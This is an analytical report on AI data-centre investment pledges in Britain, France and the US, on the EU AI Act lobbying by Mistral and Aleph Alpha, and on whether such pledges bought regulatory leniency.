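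In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the Cobalt Park site before the announcement. OpenAI intended to be Nscale's customer, and buyers of computing power don't always inspect the building. But a visit would have shown that the site was far from ready to have 8,000 new chips installed within about six months.

OpenAI had put Stargate UK on hold by then. On April 9, 2026, it said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI called this a pause, which left open the possibility that a policy change would revive the project, though some later accounts describe it as a withdrawal.

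### Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion

Lanarkshire, a former center of heavy industry near Glasgow, has made more progress. Starmer unveiled its AI Growth Zone in January 2026 with £5 million of state money and £8.2 billion of private investment, according to Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*. The developer, DataVita, already had a data center there.

In July 2026, the Guardian found that this project's developers had misrepresented their plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to the site, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, reported that the investigation had found the case for the project to be "bunk." At Epoch AI's prices, enough AI computing to use that much power, about a gigawatt, would cost roughly four times the headline sum.

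Six weeks later the government announced that the zone had secured £300 million of financing, less than 4% of the headline £8.2 billion. The money will let DataVita expand its existing data center and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). Danny Quinn, the company's managing director, contrasted the project with the "plenty of talk" elsewhere, saying that work was well advanced and that "every megawatt is contracted." He was presumably referring only to the part with financing. DataVita has also applied for permission to build a third data center, DV4, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*.

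The jobs figure is ambiguous. The UK government expects the wider development to "support" more than 3,400 jobs, while Stephen Flynn, the Scottish government's economy secretary, welcomed more than 3,400 "new" ones in the same release. That is around 300 jobs per billion dollars, some 15 times the rate of permanent jobs that Louisiana expects from Meta, so much of the total must be construction work or jobs at other companies.

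Lanarkshire also differs from Loughton because the state now has money at risk. The National Wealth Fund, which the UK government owns, has guaranteed £202 million of the financing, so the public may have to repay the lenders if DataVita doesn't. One of those lenders is the Scottish National Investment Bank, which is also publicly owned. None of this counts as spending unless DataVita defaults, but it gives the UK and Scottish governments a reason to want the project finished even after the ministers who announced it have left. Their planning and environmental officials will have to judge a company whose failure could cost the state far more than the original £5 million.

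### Did the pause give OpenAI leverage?

OpenAI's mention of "regulation" in its April statement raised the suspicion that it was using Stargate UK to bargain. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, suggested to Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press for clearer support and more policy certainty.

The most likely subject was copyright. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text and images, and in Britain it is disputed when they need permission. The government at first leaned toward letting companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception for text and data mining, which it linked to growth and investment in AI in its response to the government's consultation. Musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa led a campaign against the opt-out plan, and in late March 2026 ministers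 retreated to a holding position that did not give AI companies open access to copyrighted works.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK about two weeks later. If the pause was a threat over copyright, it had no visible effect in the short run. Five days afterward, Matthew Evans of techUK, the industry's trade association, told the Commons committee that ministers had made clear the opt-out was "no longer on the table." Ministers had also already abandoned a policy the industry liked while they were still hoping for its investment, which counts against the idea that the original announcement had given OpenAI much influence.

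Copyright may not have mattered much to Stargate UK, which was meant to run OpenAI's models for British users such as public services and banks, not to train new ones. Hasell told MPs that running models is not subject to the same copyright restrictions as training them. Milward disagreed, arguing that limits on data mining also affect companies that adapt or run a model, because the computer has to be able to read data. Even if he is right, the rules would be a bigger obstacle to a training center.

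The complaint about energy was easier to verify. Evans cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that electricity for a 100-megawatt data center costs about £220 million a year in Britain, compared with £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. That difference alone could lead a company that can put its computers almost anywhere to choose Texas, even without a dispute over copyright.

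OpenAI also had its own reasons, as it was preparing to sell shares and cutting back its spending plans. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to blame British regulation when the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues and more rules, including the European Union's AI Act.

The government eventually acted on electricity through the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, but it would be an exaggeration to credit OpenAI. Developers of all sizes had complained about the grid for years, and Microsoft's departure from Loughton was more recent and just as embarrassing for the government. If the companies had leverage, it came from a shared problem and worked on energy policy, where ministers already agreed with them.

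### The missing AI bill

Britain still has no law aimed at the most powerful AI models, although Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing them. Later that year, ministers said they would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing into legal duties. They then postponed the bill several times, and in 2025 they began discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, peers expected the government to leave the bill out of the King's Speech, the list of planned laws, again.

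This may be connected to the investments. Starmer introduced the January 2025 pledges by saying that "the AI industry needs a government that is on their side," and the government complained in the same release that "blockers" had controlled the public debate. Having just presented £14 billion from technology companies, he would have found it awkward to publish a bill that some of them disliked.

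But the delay has several other explanations. Starmer supported AI as a general policy, and he might have put off the bill even if no company had pledged to invest. The fight over copyright made any AI bill a target for amendments. Ministers also wanted good relations with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. Nscale and DataVita, whose projects ministers promoted, build data centers and don't develop leading models, so a law on those models would hardly have affected them. OpenAI is the exception because it does develop such models, but it promised Britain very little.

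Rules might not have driven investors away. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told Computer Weekly that an AI bill would help people who build data centers and start companies by giving them clarity. Evans asked for similar clarity on copyright law, which his members considered less certain in Britain than in the EU, the United States or Japan. Investors can dislike having no rules as much as having strict ones, although techUK also wanted the eventual rules to be competitive.

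Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, has given a different reason to wait. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that he has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A serious argument for this order is that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and a British law would have limited reach over how they train them. The argument against it is that international talks can take years, and Britain could at least regulate the models companies offer there in the meantime.

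Burnham, the new prime minister, did not make the pledges of 2024 and 2025, so he should have found the bill easier to revive if it had stalled because it threatened Starmer's reputation. It remains stalled, which suggests a lasting government preference or a continuing need for investment.

Ministers have also pressed regulators to do more for economic growth. In January 2025, eight days after Starmer launched his AI plan, the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Removing a particular official from an independent regulator is stronger evidence of pressure than anything in the history of the AI bill. But the ministers' demand for growth covered the whole economy, and they could have made it without any AI pledges.

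The authority has not simply become lenient with the companies that ministers praise. In October 2026 it proposed tougher oversight of Microsoft, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026), a report in the magazine Business Matters. Microsoft had been prominent in the 2025 state visit. The proposal is not a penalty and the authority could still soften it, but an agency trying to protect politically favored investors would have had reason to leave Microsoft alone.

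### The Data Centre Covenant

Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant with his Budget on October 28, 2026. It encourages all data centers to meet five tests, which are mandatory for those that want the government's help as "strategic" projects. The covenant concerns energy, planning and environmental policy and does not regulate AI models.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets out the tests:

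1. Data centers should pay for the energy costs they create and help to lower other people's bills.
2. Developers should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with investment that reflects the size of the project.
3. They should protect nature, use little water and publish their energy and water consumption each year.
4. They should create lasting local jobs and apprenticeships and favor British suppliers and technology.
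5. They should strengthen Britain's security.

New facilities should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means that for every watt the computers use, the site uses no more than 0.3 watts for cooling and everything else. At full capacity, Stargate's campus in Abilene would have a ratio of almost 1.5, although its average over a year is probably lower. Other requirements are less specific. Developers should reuse waste heat "wherever practical" and make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware, and officials will have to decide what those phrases mean.

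In return, ministers will help strategic projects get grid connections and planning decisions sooner. In exceptional cases, developers may generate electricity on site until a permanent connection is ready. *Completely lacking in teeth* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a "ministerial control centre" will oversee this help, which includes reserving grid connections.

The government's case starts with national security. If hospitals and the armed forces come to depend on AI, the Treasury argues, Britain shouldn't rely almost entirely on computers in other countries, because it could lose access to them in a shortage. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030. In April, the chair of the Commons committee put total data center capacity, for all purposes, at around 1.6 gigawatts. The Treasury also argues that new data centers could reduce household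 bills by spreading the fixed costs of the electricity system over more users. That is plausible if the data centers pay for the extra lines and power plants they need, a condition that utility regulators are also arguing about in Louisiana and Michigan.

The Covenant improves on the 2025 press releases in one respect, because ministers are asking for something in exchange for their support. A company that wants to move ahead in the grid connection queue must make "credible commitments" for the capacity it requests. That should discourage speculative projects, which Evans told MPs were holding up the queue. A similar requirement might have exposed the weaknesses of the Loughton project before Starmer praised it.

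But faster connections won't help data centers that have no customers. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reported the day after the Budget that only 13% of Britain's planned data center capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant, according to a study by the research group Science Works. One of the study's contributors, Will Stone, suggested that demand for computing power in Britain "might be low too." If so, giving data centers priority could delay housing or factories waiting for the same electricity, without producing the AI capacity the government wants.

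Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and that Britain was "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries cracked down. Denmark, for example, is moving data centers to the back of its grid queue. Two left-wing Irish politicians, Brid Smith and Paul Murphy, cited Ireland as a warning. Data centers used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025, and Murphy said they had taken up all the renewable capacity added since 2017.

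They worry most about on-site generation. Several large projects, including some near Slough and Cardiff, are considering gas turbines, according to BBC reporting that Alexander cites. A government spokesperson replied that ministers "firmly expect" data centers to use clean British power and would allow exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances." xAI's "temporary" turbines in Mississippi suggest that such exceptions can be hard to keep small. In Britain, grid connections can take more than ten years, so a generator installed as a stopgap could run for much of a data center's useful life.

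Under the Covenant, ministers will also help decide which developers have done enough to receive the support needed to reach the ministers' own target of 6 gigawatts. Every project they turn down makes that target harder to meet, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The scheme is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether they will be. The best early evidence would be a published list of applicants that failed a test, or of companies that lost their priority after breaking a promise.

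### Scotland tightens its planning rules

The Scottish government, by contrast, tightened its oversight of data centers shortly before the Covenant. It controls planning in Scotland, and in September 2026 it required developers of data centers above 50 megawatts to submit an environmental impact assessment, which sets out a project's likely effects before a decision on whether to allow it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Large datacentre planning applications to face new environmental impact assessments*, reported the change a month after Flynn welcomed the Lanarkshire investment. Local councils must also notify the government of large projects, and ministers promised national planning guidance.

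The number of proposals explains much of the urgency. In *Data centres planned for Scotland could use three quarters of country’s current* (2025), the technology campaign group Foxglove counted eleven planned data centers that would together need 2,000 to 3,000 megawatts, or 50% to 75% of Scotland's peak winter demand. Foxglove could confirm only the lower figure because it could not find the capacity of four projects. A year later, Alexander put the planned or announced total at 6,000 megawatts or more. Many of these projects may never be built, but councils still have to process the applications.

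Britain's grid operator, NESO, sees an advantage in putting some of this demand in Scotland. Wind farms there often produce more electricity than the lines to England can carry, and customers pay the wind farms to switch off. A nearby data center could use that power. But NESO told Alexander that its figure of up to 20% of Britain's future data center demand was not a forecast or a target for Scotland.

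Flynn's support for Lanarkshire did not stop his government from adding scrutiny, which is some evidence against the idea that politicians who claim credit for one data center will be lenient with the whole industry. It is weaker evidence of how they will treat the project they endorsed. DataVita already had its financing and was building when the government introduced the rule, so the burden may fall mainly on developers whose projects no minister had endorsed.

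Within days, a coalition of more than 70 groups pointed out a possible gap in the new requirement. Its letter of September 29, published as Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), thanked ministers for the requirement but noted that the written direction covered only new applications. A minister had told the Scottish Parliament that the requirement would apply to existing applications too. Ministers also agreed in principle that councils should not decide on large data centers until the national guidance was ready, but this pause seemed to depend on voluntary agreements between developers and councils. One council was due to decide on a large data center in Larbert on October 4, before the guidance existed.

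## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the European Union's AI Act

Britain has no law aimed at the most powerful AI models, but the European Union has had one, the AI Act, since 2024. In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to make it much weaker by proposing that companies developing such models largely regulate themselves. French and German leaders were supporting two of those companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, as national champions, meaning domestic firms that a government promotes to represent the country in an industry. That dispute was about rules for AI models themselves, whereas French president Emmanuel Macron's later announcement of €109 billion for data centers mainly raises questions of planning and environmental law.

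### Regulating models or their uses

The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties in "high-risk" areas such as hiring and education. It had few provisions on general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which companies can build into almost any product. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for obligations on the developers of these models. The obligations included checks on fundamental rights, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

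The Parliament still had to reach a deal with the member states. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct," according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story. The phrase is close to a contradiction, but The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up and the rules would bind those that did, with no penalties at first. Developers would also have to write model cards, documents describing how a model works.

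The Paypers reported that the governments argued the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. They also objected to what they called untested norms. Their argument about use has some merit, since the same model can help a doctor or write jokes. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or fix the model's flaws. If the law puts all the duties on that company, it puts none on the model's developer, who could fix them.

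### Two companies with access to ministers

Aleph Alpha had been making almost the same argument, insisting in lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl that the law should regulate the uses of models, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Robert Habeck, the economy minister. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat that August as a guest. After meeting French and Italian officials in October, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI.

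Memos from Habeck's ministry show that officials were looking for credit for their work on AI while also worrying about competitiveness. In April 2023, before the European Parliament had voted on the AI Act, they were planning a round table on AI with large companies and a few startups, and proposed inviting Aleph Alpha. The ministry recommended making its own AI work visible because the media were covering the field so heavily. In another memo for the round table, it warned that German companies could become locked in to foreign suppliers, that talent was leaving, and that Germany would have little control over the technology without its own models.

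Mistral was younger and smaller than Aleph Alpha, with 22 employees. Just over two months after it was founded in April 2023, its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department. Mistral and another French startup, Dust, also had dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterward that he had said something one week and seen the top of the French state make an announcement based on it the next. His quoted comment doesn't mention the AI Act.

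### Aleph Alpha's half a billion dollars

On November 6, 2023, about two weeks before journalists reported on the joint paper, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced a "total investment of more than half a billion US Dollars." Silicon Canals reported that Habeck attended the announcement, and a photo caption in the company's press release lists him among the investors' representatives.

Less than a quarter of Aleph Alpha's €470 million investment package bought shares in the company. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* lists €110 million in equity, €300 million in research funding and €60 million in promised orders. The research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind Lidl's parent company, according to Fortune (2024). That averages €30 million a year. Fortune reported that Aleph Alpha confirmed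 this structure only well after the fact.

The announcement was not strictly false. Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* reported at the time that the sum included "commitments for joint business development," though the companies gave no details. The grant was also real money, and Aleph Alpha said it came without conditions. But an equity investment shows that someone expects the company to become more valuable, while a grant or an order doesn't. Readers who saw Habeck beside the investors couldn't tell how much of the sum was equity. There is no evidence that Habeck knew the breakdown either.

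His appearance can't have caused Germany's position on the Act, since he had called for lighter rules about a week earlier. Ministers had also been meeting the company for months by then.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O, Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the French ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or own shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral stake had reportedly earned him €23 million. PYMNTS reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral of influencing the French government's position to weaken the Act.

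O appeared to have changed his mind. As a minister in 2022 he had said that "we need more regulation," even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. The next year he helped organize an open letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would jeopardize Europe's competitiveness.

In May 2026, he testified under oath before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records him saying that his positions had not moved "one iota" and that the provisions he opposed appeared only in September 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with the European Parliament's vote in June 2023, though he may have meant the later idea of regulating models by the computing power used to train them. He compared this to regulating hammers instead of banning people from hitting each other with them, and Cyrielle Chatelain,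 the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

O's explanation is plausible, because someone can favor regulation and still object to a particular rule. He also told the inquiry that he regretted a delay to the high-risk rules, which would protect children and apply to his new education company. But his consistency doesn't rebut Morin-Desailly's accusation, because even if he was sincere, a former minister with a large shareholding and access to Macron could have had more influence than anyone else who shared his opinion.

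Mistral's talk of European independence also became less convincing in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying against the rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap doesn't prove that it was, and Mistral had its own good reasons to oppose the rules.

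### What the final Act required

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour meeting. They dropped most of the binding obligations the Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, including the fundamental rights checks. Developers have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

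The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk," who must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold, so neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha would initially have faced the strictest rules.

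The three governments did not get self-regulation, but they won much of what the companies wanted. The duties are legally binding, and developers that break them can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can still use codes of practice to show compliance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable," and Andrulis said it was fine.

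Mistral may since have outgrown its exemption. In October 2026 it presented Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only 49 billion of them are active at a time, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA, pas seulement dans les discours* (2026). Researchers often estimate the computation used in training as six calculations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. By that rule, Large 4 would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a model of its size.

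### The champions and the Act since 2024

Aleph Alpha did not become Germany's equivalent of OpenAI. By September 2024, Fortune was reporting that customers were complaining and senior staff were leaving. The Canadian company Cohere later bought it, according to *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Energy Connects.

Mistral has done much better. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, as O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported. In early results, its Large 4 model was competitive with open Chinese models on several tasks but not with the best American systems.

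Macron promoted Mistral most enthusiastically after the Act was settled. He called the company a stroke of "French genius," according to Fortune (2025). In a television interview quoted in Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, he told viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, and Macron offered to call them, according to Huang's account in the French Tech Journal. Huang said the companies came forward within days.

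The rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. That March, Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission would weaken them under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration, which has also tried to override US states' AI laws. The EU has retreated further on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and by May 2026 Chatelain was treating a delay as certain. Friedrich Merz, who succeeded Scholz as chancellor, wanted to go further. *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, an article in a left-wing newspaper, reported that he promised at the Hanover industrial fair in April 2026 to take industrial AI out of the EU rules (Edinger, 2026).

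### Pride or competitiveness?

These later changes suggest that the governments' position in 2023 came more from a general wish for lighter regulation than from a wish to protect two startups. In 2023 they had argued that the law should regulate uses instead of models. Less than three years later, the EU was delaying the rules on uses, and Merz, from a different party than Scholz or Habeck, was asking for exemptions that would help manufacturers. Loyalty to Aleph Alpha would explain only the 2023 position.

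Italy also signed the joint paper, although it had no model developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Self-regulation would have helped OpenAI and Google at least as much as the European firms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to Big Tech's lobbying. Three months later, the group concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been decisive. Both explanations could be right, but the group had followed the negotiations closely and evidently still found it hard to say whose lobbying had mattered most.

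The two companies probably made France and Germany push harder. Ministers could point to a real European business that might suffer, which is more persuasive than a general warning about innovation. The governments' argument also matched Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, which hints at the company's influence, though the Commission's 2021 draft already regulated AI according to its uses before either government needed persuading.

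There is less evidence that politicians were protecting their own reputations. That explanation would be stronger if Macron had publicly backed Mistral before November 2023 and then resisted the rules, but his best-known endorsements came later. France did have a financial interest in Mistral, because its state investment bank, Bpifrance, was an early shareholder. Notes from the French government's meetings with O and Mensch would be the best evidence of how much that interest mattered.

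Asked in November 2026 how Mistral would do under Marine Le Pen, the far-right politician who leads the polls for the 2027 presidential election, Mensch replied, "We are not a personal project of Macron." According to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), he expects support from across the political spectrum. He has a reason to say so before an election, but the case for a European supplier grew stronger in June, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks.

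### Macron's €109 billion

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, partly as a response to Stargate. The largest pledge, worth up to €50 billion, came from the Emirati investment fund MGX after Macron personally negotiated an agreement with the president of the United Arab Emirates. The Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion, and Fluidstack, a cloud-computing startup, pledged €10 billion for a supercomputing site. Fluidstack later abandoned the project, which removed about 9% of the announced total.

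In January 2026, the Ministère chargé de l’Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) reported that developers had secured 26 of the 63 sites officials considered suitable. Developers were seeking 28.6 GW in total and had both a site and grid connection commitments for 5.8 GW, about 20%. These numbers include projects from outside the summit, so they don't show what share of the €109 billion is under contract. The minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the commitments were turning into concrete progress, but the ministry gave no figure for data centers built or operating.

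MGX plans to build its campus in Fouju, southeast of Paris, with Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance. Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) gives the campus's eventual capacity as 1.4 GW. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, €50 billion would roughly cover that capacity, including the computers. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the partners had doubled the planned capacity to 3 GW, which would cost about as much as all the investment Macron announced at the summit.

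Meanwhile, new pledges have drawn attention away from the old ones. At the Choose France investment summit in June 2026, companies promised more than €110 billion for AI and data centers, including up to €75 billion from SoftBank. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reported warnings that grid limits and approvals could delay these investments. A second event in November, covering all industries, produced a total of €42.5 billion, only €14.9 billion of it for new projects, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026).

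The job numbers are modest. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Trendeo showing €67 billion of French data center investment in 2025 and 2,800 jobs, or about 42 per billion euros. The benefits to French independence are also questionable. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) reports a parliamentary inquiry's finding that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the power reserved for data center projects. Even O, who wants more data centers in Europe, has worried about the EU subsidizing foreign-owned ones.

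France has openly made data centers easier to approve. A recent law lets the government classify them as projects of major national interest, which moves building permits from local authorities to the state and speeds up changes to local plans. A member of parliament complained, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, that the government seemed to want to use these procedures at Fouju. Macron's wish for a legacy is not the only explanation for the law, since it is not specific to the projects he announced and Le Pen's party has also supported faster construction.

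The project still faces some scrutiny. The national commission for public debate is overseeing a consultation on Fouju, where residents and politicians have raised environmental concerns. But the state that grants the special status also owns Bpifrance, one of the project's partners, so whoever wins the presidency in 2027, the state would lose money if the campus failed.

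## Federal oversight of companies that made pledges at the White House

Through Bpifrance, the French state owns part of a campus that it also regulates. The US government made a similar arrangement in August 2025, when it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Most technology companies gave Donald Trump large investment figures to announce rather than shares. At a White House dinner that September, he asked several chief executives how much they were investing in the United States. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

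Trump appoints most of the officials who decide whether these companies face federal lawsuits under competition, consumer and labor law. He also has a large say in whether the federal government, the states or nobody writes rules for AI models. If pledges lead to gentler treatment, there should be signs of it in decisions about both lawsuits and rules.

### The cases that agencies dropped

When Trump succeeded Joe Biden, he inherited federal investigations, lawsuits and other actions against companies. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes Trump, tracks these cases. Its August 2025 report, *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, lists 142 of them against 104 technology companies. Within about six months of Trump taking office, agencies had dropped 38 and halted nine, a third of the total.

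Few of those 47 had much to do with AI. Crypto companies account for 23 and financial technology companies for 11. Three of the other 13 were Labor Department investigations of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and of two companies that came up in the same inquiry. The total counts two mergers twice, once under each company's name.

A second report, Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, covers all industries for Trump's first year back in office and lists 159 canceled or frozen actions against 166 companies. Public Citizen's own page lists 145 canceled and 14 frozen, while Bloomberg Government's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) gave 162 and 14. Public Citizen estimates that 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, but 79% of that comes from the crypto company Ripple and from Trevor Milton, the convicted founder of the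 truck maker Nikola, whom Trump pardoned.

These counts cover only inherited cases that became public, so a new lawsuit doesn't offset an old one that an agency drops. They also don't show how many of a predecessor's cases a new president normally drops. Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025) added that an open investigation doesn't mean a company broke the law and that a frozen one can restart. Public Citizen itself makes the first of these two points.

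A few cases meet the stricter test for lenient enforcement because nobody still disputed the conduct. BitMEX, for example, had pleaded guilty before Trump pardoned it and canceled its $100 million fine, but it is a crypto exchange and was not building data centers.

### What happened to the biggest investors

The companies spending the most on AI had a more mixed experience. The table lists some of their pledges alongside cases they faced when Trump took office.

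| Company | Pledge | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 billion with partners (Stargate), January 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of data collection and misinformation | Still open in August 2025 |
| Apple | $500 billion, February 2025; raised to $600 billion at the White House in August | Justice Department antitrust suit over smartphones | Still open in August 2025 |
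| Microsoft | Up to $80 billion a year, September 2025 | FTC challenge to its purchase of the game maker Activision | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Meta | At least $600 billion through 2028, September 2025 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigation of its use of financial data in advertising | Frozen in February 2025, closed in September |
| Meta | Same | FTC antitrust suit over social media | A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025; the FTC appealed in January 2026 |
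| Google | $250 billion over two years, September 2025 | Justice Department antitrust suit over search | The department stopped asking for a sale of AI holdings in March 2025; a judge refused in September to order the sale of the Chrome browser |
| Amazon | $20 billion in Pennsylvania, June 2025, announced with the state's governor | FTC suit over Prime subscriptions | Settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025 |
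| Amazon | Same | Investigation of discrimination against pregnant workers | Dismissed by January 2026 |

The timing weakens the case that the pledges caused the leniency. The FTC gave up on Microsoft's merger four months before the dinner, after failing to block it in court. The consumer bureau froze its Meta investigation in February 2025, along with every other case it had. It closed that investigation in the month of the dinner, which looks suspicious, but the freeze came long before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dismissed the Amazon case after Trump told agencies to stop relying on "disparate impact," a way of proving discrimination from unequal results without showing intent. His order applied to every employer, including those that had made no pledges.

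The Justice Department made a concession to Google by dropping its demand that the company sell its AI holdings. It still asked for the sale of Chrome, which would have hurt Google much more, but the judge rejected that request.

In August 2025, Public Citizen listed 16 federal matters involving Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, whose leaders had all attended Trump's inauguration. Agencies had halted one of them. At the rate for the whole technology sector, they would have dropped or halted about five. The comparison is rough because some entries bundle hundreds of labor complaints, and because Trump's firings at the National Labor Relations Board had left it unable to finalize decisions, so a case could remain open with nobody able to finish it.

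The administration also brought a case of its own in April 2025, when the FTC sued Uber for allegedly signing customers up to a subscription without telling them. Amazon paid its $2.5 billion to settle a similar complaint about Prime, despite having donated $1 million to the inauguration and reportedly paid Melania Trump $28 million under a licensing deal for a documentary. If Amazon hoped these payments would get it out of the case, they achieved little, although settling can still benefit a company that might have lost more at trial.

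Even the cases that continued may be connected to the pledges. An open lawsuit gives a company a reason to keep pleasing the president, so the company may have made its pledge because of the lawsuit, or it may receive lenient treatment later. In a release accompanying the August 2025 report, Public Citizen warned that agencies might still drop or weaken cases against Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. The FTC's appeal against Meta is evidence against this interpretation, because the commission appealed four months after the pledge, when it could easily have accepted its defeat.

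### Trying to stop the states

The administration has openly tried to reduce one kind of oversight, the rules for AI models. Congress hadn't passed a general AI law, so most of the rules came from the states. On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years.

The clause would have let states keep laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up permits and zoning, but not laws that imposed special requirements on AI systems. According to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, the clause might also have covered data centers, because the bill's definition of an AI system included hardware and utilities. The bill never used the words "data center." The group also opposed the measure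 and wanted to influence an election, but the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents lawmakers of both parties, had the same concern at the time.

House Republicans defeated an attempt in committee to remove the moratorium, by 29 votes to 24. The Senate later voted 99–1 to remove it, the Atlantic Council reported. Congress then left similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

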